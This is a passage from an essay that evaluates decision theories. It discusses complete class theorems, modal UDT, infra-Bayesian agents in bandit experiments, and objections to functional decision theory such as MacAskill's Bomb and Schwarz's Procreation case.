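| C | 2 | 2 |

C is not admissible, even though neither A nor B alone is better than C in both states. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 5.5 on average in each state, which is more than C is worth in that state.

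C is also never the best act, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the states. If *s* is the probability of the first state, A is worth 10 − 9*s* and B is worth 1 + 9*s*, so at least one of them is always worth 5.5 or more, while C is worth 2. In general, by the theorem, if there are finitely many states and acts, every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to the states before the agent observes anything. Conversely, a rule that maximises expected utility for a prior is admissible if that prior gives every state a positive probability.

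In the proof, each rule is a point on a graph, with its value in the first state on one axis and its value in the second on the other. The agent can also toss coins to choose between rules, which lets her reach any point on a straight line between two of these points. If a rule is admissible, nothing she can reach lies above it and to its right. There is then a straight line through its point with every reachable point on or below the line, and its slope gives the prior. In the example, the line through A and B corresponds to equal probabilities.

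The argument uses random mixtures, which is awkward if it is meant to justify having probabilities in the first place. *Complete Class* sketches a way around this by treating the results of the coin tosses as part of the state of the world.

A larger gap is that the theorem guarantees only that some prior exists, and that prior may be unreasonable. A student who is almost certain that studying causes people to fail exams can skip studying and still follow an admissible rule and maximise expected utility given her beliefs. Her prior is bad, but showing that requires evidence about exams or a principle about which priors are reasonable, and the theorem provides neither.

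The verdict also depends on how the theorist lists the states. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in each, so one-boxing isn't admissible. Suppose the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". If the predictor is right, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. Both acts are now admissible, and one-boxing is best for any prior that gives "the predictor is right" a probability above 0.5005, which is Lewis's threshold. The mathematics is equally sound for both lists. Causal theorists will say that only the first list is legitimate, because an agent's choice can affect whether the predictor is right but not whether the box is full. Choosing between the lists therefore raises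 the same dispute that already divides causal and evidential theorists.

### An agent that searches for proofs

In 2014, Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, proved a more direct result about payoffs. It concerns modal UDT, a formal version of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT is a close relative of FDT in which the agent picks the policy that looks best before observing anything. Modal UDT gets its name from its use of provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a modal logic for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own proofs.

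Both the agent and her surroundings are computer programs, and the agent can reason about both. She chooses like this:

1. She ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best, she goes through her acts and looks for a proof that performing the act would lead to that outcome.
3. She performs the first act for which she finds a proof. If she finds none, she moves on to the next outcome.
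4. If she finds no proof for any outcome, she performs a default act.

For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, because it runs the agent's own program to see what she will do. Since the predictor's run must match her own, she can prove that taking one box would bring her $1,000,000. She takes one box, because she can't prove that any act would bring her $1,001,000.

Fallenstein's theorem covers fair problems, defined as those in which one can prove in arithmetic that any two agents who act alike get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true statement that one can add to the agent's axioms so that she gets the best outcome any agent could get.

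Each act in a problem of this kind has one definite outcome, so for the proof we can let the extra axiom state which outcome each act has. The agent can then prove that a certain act leads to the best attainable outcome. She can't find an earlier proof that some act leads to an even better one. If she did, she would perform that act and, because her axioms are true, get that outcome, which no agent can attain.

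The theorem guarantees less than the word "optimal" suggests. The extra axiom is the complete list of payoffs, so the agent does well because she is given the answer. As in Sjölander's proof, the result depends mostly on knowledge of the truth. The agent must also be able to tell when no proof exists, however long she might have to search, and no real computer can always do that.

Fallenstein also showed that the extra axiom can't be the same for every problem. In an "evil" problem, anyone who does what a given rule would do gets the second-best outcome, and anyone who does something else gets the best. This formalizes Skalse's idea, and it provably meets the fairness condition, since only the act affects the reward. Each version of modal UDT fails on the evil problem designed for it. A version with stronger axioms can solve that problem but fails on its own evil problem.

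This failure might be due to ignorance, since agents following the winning rules know something the loser can't prove. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* makes this idea precise by showing that if modal UDT can prove what a rival would choose in a fair problem and what the rival would get, it does at least as well as the rival. The agent doesn't need the list of payoffs, only an added statement that arithmetic is free of contradiction. How strong that statement must be depends on the problem. This theorem is better than the first because it compares rules whose followers have similar knowledge.

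Neither theorem extends to predictors that work by proof instead of by running the agent's program. Suppose that in one world the agent gets a reward if arithmetic proves that she will say yes, and in another she gets it if arithmetic proves that she will say no. Always saying yes wins in the first world and always saying no wins in the second, but no rule of the modal kind wins in both. Such a rule's answer depends only on what is provable. If arithmetic were contradictory, everything would be provable, so the rule would give the same answer in both worlds. Winning in both would require arithmetic to prove that the rule's answers differ, and therefore that arithmetic is free of contradiction, which Gödel showed it can't prove about itself.

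*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports a related weakness. When the predictor uses a powerful proof system, an agent that always takes the same action can do better than an elaborate version of modal UDT.

### Guaranteeing the worst case

Modal UDT needs the truth about its problem, and the complete class theorem leaves the agent to find her own prior. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, is for agents who have neither. The agent keeps a set of models of the world and doesn't have to say how probable each one is. She scores every policy by its expected value under the least favourable model and picks the policy with the highest score:

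score(π) = the minimum, over all models *m* in the set, of E(u | π, m)

If any model in her set is true, her policy will on average earn at least its score, even if she never considers that model individually.

In May 2026 Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues published the first working implementation of infra-Bayesian learning agents, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They compared these agents with agents that use ordinary probabilities, mostly on "bandits", which are like slot machines with two arms. They measured *regret*, the gap between what the best policy would have earned on average and what the agent's choices earned.

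In one test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every pull, perhaps because an opponent chooses them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull, while the first guarantees only 0.3. Its regret is at most 0.3 per pull, which happens if the first arm's probability is always 0.7 and the second's is always 0.4. An agent that settles on the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per pull, because the first arm's probability could stay at 0.3 while the second's stays at 0.8.

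The ordinary agents did worse in this test partly because the researchers gave them priors that each put all their weight on one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an evenly spread prior would also have favoured the second arm. They also note that their own agent would never switch, even if the first arm kept paying more. This is sensible against an opponent who is baiting a trap, but it wastes money on an ordinary machine.

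They also tried Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the visible box and $10 as the larger prize. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the threshold Lewis's formula gives for these prizes. With 90% accuracy, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2. But the researchers had told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and apparently nothing to be pessimistic about. It took one box because, in its model, the prediction can vary with its policy. The researchers say that it chose correctly "for the correct reason", unlike EDT. A causal theorist would dispute both the choice and the reason, and comparing payoffs can't resolve that disagreement.

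The most informative test has a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is the whole story. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The ordinary agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities about which arm pays better, but none about whether the world is risky. These are the results for agents that always pull the arm they currently rate highest:

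| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Ordinary, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Ordinary, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Ordinary, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as an ordinary agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. More exploration barely helped the ordinary agent, whose catastrophe rate fell only to 64.5%. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made its median regret about 100 times as high as the ordinary agent's.

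The experiments support the conclusion that planning for the worst is a good policy for someone who may be badly wrong about the danger and can't tolerate the loss, but a poor one for someone whose estimate of the danger is about right. The implementation handles only small problems with a few possible outcomes, in which choices don't affect the next situation. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

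### Choosing the axioms and the class

The infra-Bayesian agent breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good gambles is no better than either gamble. Suppose an arm succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and she can bet on success or on failure for a $1 prize. In the worst case each bet wins with probability 0.3, so she values each at 30 cents. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, she wins with probability 0.5 whether or not the arm succeeds, so she values the coin toss at 50 cents.

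Someone who accepts independence will call this a mistake, while someone who thinks it reasonable to protect oneself against ignorance will say the axiom is wrong, as Allais said of Savage's axiom because of the choices in his paradox. Each side can validly prove theorems from its own assumptions, but whether those assumptions are acceptable is a question about reasons, which people answer partly by looking at cases like this one. Proof can therefore reduce the judgements a theorist has to make from one per problem to one per axiom, but it can't remove them.

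The other open question is whether the problems people will meet belong to the class a theorem covers. *How can we compare decision theories?* concludes that one rule can be better than another only for certain classes of problems. It gives no good formal definition of the class that presumably matters, which is the problems people are likely to face. Fallenstein's condition is formally defined, but applying it requires the program that runs the world. Someone facing two boxes usually doesn't know whether the predictor simulated her, found a proof about her or looked up her profession.

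Even a worst-case guarantee covers only the cases someone thought to include. In the trap experiment, the designers built the agent's models so that only the higher-reward arm could be dangerous. If the other arm were the dangerous one, the cautious agent would start by pulling it and avoiding the safe arm.

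## Functional decision theory as a worked example of evaluation

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent couldn't consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a single rule that recommends both. Critics have since tested it on cases that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't choose, and defenders have tried to fill gaps in the theory. This work provides enough material to judge the reasoning behind the rule as well as its answers.

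### The cases and the reason

Yudkowsky and Soares work through nine dilemmas, and their main argument for FDT is that it does much better in them than its rivals. But the dilemmas are not independent tests. Lewis had already argued that the twin prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the transparent Newcomb problem is exactly equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. In their version of the hitchhiker, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and wants $1,000, so paying the driver corresponds to leaving behind the visible $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem.

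Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the money is more vivid in the box problem and that cheating a rescuer feels immoral, and they conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. They may be right, but their explanation also weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for FDT. If people would pay because they feel obliged to the driver, their verdict doesn't support a rule that recommends paying for a different reason.

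FDT's answers rest on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. In their example, two distant calculators work out the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green one would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares think the prediction in Newcomb's problem is connected to the agent's choice in the way the calculators' answers are connected to each other, while the lesion is connected to it only in the way their colours are. When the agent imagines choosing differently, she should therefore imagine the prediction changing too, but not the lesion.

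They add that agents following CDT or EDT would want to commit themselves beforehand to taking one transparent box, and that an agent following EDT would pay for a blindfold, while an agent following FDT needs neither. But they say that these arguments are persuasive because FDT brings higher payoffs, so the arguments depend on how payoffs should be measured, which is disputed.

The cases alone show only that FDT suits someone who would take one box, smoke, pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. CDT with a few added exceptions would suit the same person. The reason given for FDT also explains why predictors and lesions differ, and it should tell us what to do about a predictor nobody has described yet. But that reason needs its own support. The calculator example shows that one calculator's answer is excellent evidence of the other's, which an evidentialist would accept, but not that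 an agent should choose as if she were setting both answers at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the worry that FDT's success in their "hand-picked dilemmas" might not carry over to other problems, because agents that follow FDT seem deluded about what they control. They reply that an agent in a deterministic world can perform only one act, so a causal decision theorist also has to imagine alternatives that can't happen. This is a fair answer to the charge of delusion, but it gives no estimate of how often FDT would go wrong on other problems.

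### Imagining a different output

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes EDT, CDT and FDT as different ways of building hypothetical worlds. To evaluate an act, EDT makes large changes to the agent's picture of the world, CDT makes minimal ones, and FDT is somewhere in between. If this is all that separates the theories, FDT needs a definite method for making the changes before it counts as a decision rule.

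To apply FDT, an agent must work out what else would be true if its decision function returned "two-box", even when the function actually returns "one-box". This is difficult because the function's output for a given input is necessary, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for this, which is why their formula has to be given a map of what depends on what.

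In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, explains why the gap is hard to fill. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing is a contradiction, from which it follows that the box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways of imagining that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. For example, addition might make an exception for those two numbers, or "1048" might name some other number. Similarly, FDT might return "two-box" in this problem alone, or it might be a different rule that gives different answers everywhere. Schwarz points out that on the second reading, an agent could choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

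It is also unclear which things compute the agent's function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where an ordinary one shows a minus. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculator is running a different algorithm. If it means "positive", the algorithm is the same and only the notation differs. If, as MacAskill thinks, there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct, then there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

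An obvious repair is to use ordinary conditional probabilities, so that the agent asks how well off she would expect to be if she learned that her function returned each act. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, objects that this turns FDT into a version of EDT. Learning that her function returns "smoke" would be evidence that she has the lesion, so under the repaired rule she would refrain. Counting only evidence about other algorithms doesn't help, because the story could include a program that checks people for the lesion and then damages their health.

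Abram Demski, a researcher who defends rules of this kind, concedes in comments on MacAskill's post that the difficulty is serious. But he thinks CDT can't avoid it either, because physics is mathematical too, so imagining a different physical event may mean imagining a mathematical falsehood. He also points to modal UDT, the proof-searching agent, as a precise version that works in simple settings. Even if he is right about CDT, its supporters can check their maps by experiment. For example, researchers could settle whether smoking causes cancer by assigning people at random to smoke. FDT's supporters have no such check, because nobody can assign a different output to a mathematical function.

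### Who draws the map

The smoking lesion shows how much FDT's answer depends on the map. The calculations for EDT and CDT are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but FDT needs a new map. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a connection from the decision function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but none from the function to the cancer in the smoking lesion.

Let *c* be the value of the agent's chance of escaping cancer, when that chance is the same whatever her function returns. The two possible maps then give:

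| Map | Refrain | Smoke | FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function connected to cancer | $990,000 | $11,000 | refrain |
| Function not connected to cancer | c | c + $1,000 | smoke |

(In their full treatment, the lesion decides which of two functions the agent runs, one that likes smoking and one that doesn't. She can't tell which is hers, so the advantage of smoking is $1,000 multiplied by her probability of having the lesion.)

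Yudkowsky and Soares credit their formula with recommending both one-boxing and smoking, but the formula would work equally well with a map that connects cancer to the function and one that doesn't. The two answers differ because Yudkowsky and Soares judge that cancer doesn't depend on the function. That judgement is sensible, since a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. But a theorist who already thinks smoking is right has a motive to leave the connection out, and nothing in the rule would stop a theorist from drawing it.

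Intermediate cases make this more serious. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor isn't modelling anyone's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would two-box in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Demski is willing to accept that, but also suggests that a Scottish agent's choice could be weakly connected to other Scots' choices. If a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children helps explain her choice, a different output for her might mean a different choice for them too. It is unclear whether that would be enough to change the prediction.

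### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which FDT seems to recommend something terrible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb, which she can see and which will burn her to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and wrote a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her again.

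Consider first which policy she would want to have before the prediction. Assume that the simulation also saw a bomb and a note. If her policy is to take Left even then, the predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves Left empty. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. The average costs are:

- a policy of taking Left: D × 10^−24
- a policy of taking Right: $100

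Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than $10^26, or 100 trillion trillion dollars. Someone who crosses a road to save a few dollars accepts a far greater risk of death for far less money.

When she chooses, the bomb is in front of her, so Left costs her *D* and Right costs her $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right, but FDT recommends Left. FDT therefore violates a principle that MacAskill proposes any acceptable rule must satisfy. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent must choose the act with the best outcome if she knows exactly what each act would lead to.

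Both calculations are correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already favored the first in a case of their own. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and targets only people she expects to pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An agent following FDT therefore refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will lose the agent $1,000,000. The same reasoning applies in the Bomb, where the mistake is rarer and the result is worse.

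Demski accepts the verdict for that reason. He compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. MacAskill finds it odd to judge a choice by earlier probabilities. He argues that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should have the hummus. Demski replies that the best policy beforehand was to eat whichever she turned out to like, which answers the sandwich example. His gambler comparison is less convincing. The gambler can't take back a bet she has lost, but the agent facing the bomb can still save her life for $100, and the prediction on the note would then be correct.

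*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) denies that the agent knows she will burn, because she might be the predictor's simulation. If the simulation takes Left, the real agent will find Left empty and save $100. This argument depends on how the predictor works, and a commenter asks what would happen if it had carefully analysed the agent's brain without simulating her. FDT would apparently still recommend Left, but the agent would have no particular reason to think she was a simulation. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a self-interested simulation wouldn't care what happened to the real agent. The argument also isn't specific to FDT, since Neal used the same uncertainty to show that CDT can recommend one-boxing.

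Other commenters on the 2025 post deny that FDT recommends Left. One points out that under FDT the agent chooses a response to every note she might see. Someone who always did the opposite of what the note predicted would make the prediction in every truthful note wrong, so a predictor this reliable could hardly ever leave one. Under that commenter's assumptions about how often notes appear and how often they are true, FDT recommends Right to someone who reads that the predictor expected Right. Another commenter would still take Left, to influence what the predictor expects of people who read such a note. The commenters disagree partly because MacAskill's story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. But if people who know the rule well can derive opposite answers from the same story, neither answer is a very secure test of the rule.

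*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares the predictor to a criminal who locks a company's data and demands $100, but attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company known to refuse will almost never be attacked, though it will suffer badly if the criminal misjudges it. On this view, critics of functional decision theory judge the choice to refuse once an attack has happened, while defenders judge the policy of refusing, and the meaning of "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right.

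Other recent defenders interpret rules like FDT as a way of keeping commitments, much as in resolute choice. The agent resolves to do, in every situation, whatever she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Facing the bomb, she would take Left out of loyalty to her earlier self, while admitting that Right would be better for her. This interpretation makes the choice easier to understand, but its defenders give up the claim that FDT is the standard of rational choice. CDT could be the correct standard for acts, with FDT describing which commitments are worth making. MacAskill similarly proposes using CDT to assess characters as well as acts, so that defecting could be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

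Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which people who follow FDT suffer a loss even when the prediction is correct. While everyone is asleep, a predictor who is 99.9% accurate works out who would cut off their own leg, for no further benefit, thirty years after waking. The predictor wakes only those people. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, and almost everyone who follows FDT and wakes up will have to do it. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000 and no driver to feel grateful to. Someone who would pay the driver but refuse to cut off the leg probably has a different reason for paying than the one FDT gives.

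### Schwarz's Procreation

Schwarz's case removes even the advantage of having a good policy. A woman is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make her life miserable. She would still rather exist miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. (Schwarz tells the story in the first person.)

Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a life with children 20, and never existing 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against having children, there is a 90% chance that her father would have had none. If it recommended having them, she would certainly exist. FDT's scores are then:

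- having children: 20
- not having children: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

She has children if she follows FDT. Under CDT, she takes her existence as given, compares 20 with 100, and has none. Schwarz concludes that people in this situation have much worse lives if they follow FDT.

In the Bomb, the predictor examined the agent, so her disposition to take Left could have kept the bomb out of the box. The woman's disposition couldn't have influenced her father's choice, because he made it before she was born. Someone choosing a rule for her alone, even at her birth, would therefore pick CDT. There is a case for FDT only if one chooses a rule for father and daughter together and counts people who never exist as scoring zero. Among people who exist, FDT's followers get 20 and CDT's followers get 100.

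A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the story is impossible. If each generation exists only because the one before made the same choice, the explanation goes back forever. And if the father was certain to choose as his daughter does, she could not both exist and choose not to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant the father would only probably make the same choice, so there is no contradiction. He added that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better.

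Defenders have a better reply. FDT's formula concerns the output for one particular set of beliefs and aims, which a father and daughter hardly ever share in full. If the differences between them matter, his choice doesn't depend on the output she is considering, and FDT lets her stay childless. But if the smallest difference removes this dependence, FDT would also stop recommending cooperation with anyone who wasn't a perfect copy, and would recommend two-boxing against most predictors. Defenders must say how much similarity is required, and give the same answer for fathers as for predictors.

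### Specifying the rule first

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* shows what a more definite rule might look like. The agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision procedure, relabelling their inputs and outputs if necessary. MacAskill's two calculators count as a match without anyone having to decide whether they really run the same algorithm. For each match, she works out the best choice assuming the other process's output will match hers, allowing for the probability that the match isn't genuine. If that choice is better than CDT's, she adopts it.

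One can work out this version's answers without consulting anyone's verdict. Let *s* be the probability that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is running a match for the agent's procedure, and suppose the agent expects the opaque box to be empty otherwise. One-boxing is then worth *s* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing, her default, is worth $1,000, so she takes one box whenever *s* is above 0.001. If the predictor is certain to base the prediction only on nationality, she takes both boxes, since her choice can't change where she was born. If she can tell whether she is in the predictor's simulation, she takes one box inside it and both boxes outside.

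The formula also weakens another of MacAskill's objections, that FDT must switch abruptly from two boxes to one as a simple process gradually becomes more like a predictor. If *s* rises gradually, so does the advantage of one-boxing, and the agent switches where the two choices are equally good. Demski notes that any rule that maximises expected utility switches in this way. Finding the matches still takes judgement, which the post calls "trained common sense", but a theorist can make that judgement before knowing which answer it will lead to.

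Yudkowsky and Soares began with well-known dilemmas, showed that FDT gave the answers they wanted, and left the method for drawing the map as an open problem. A more informative evaluation would start with the map. The theorist could describe how the lesion, the predictor or the father works to someone who doesn't know which verdict the theorist favours, and ask that person to draw the connections. The theorist would next state the reason precisely enough to say whether a shared nationality or a shared upbringing counts, derive answers to held-out cases, and only then compare those answers with anyone's verdicts. A supporter who reached Left in the Bomb this way could accept it, as Demski does, or give up the reason that led there, but could no longer avoid it by redrawing the map.
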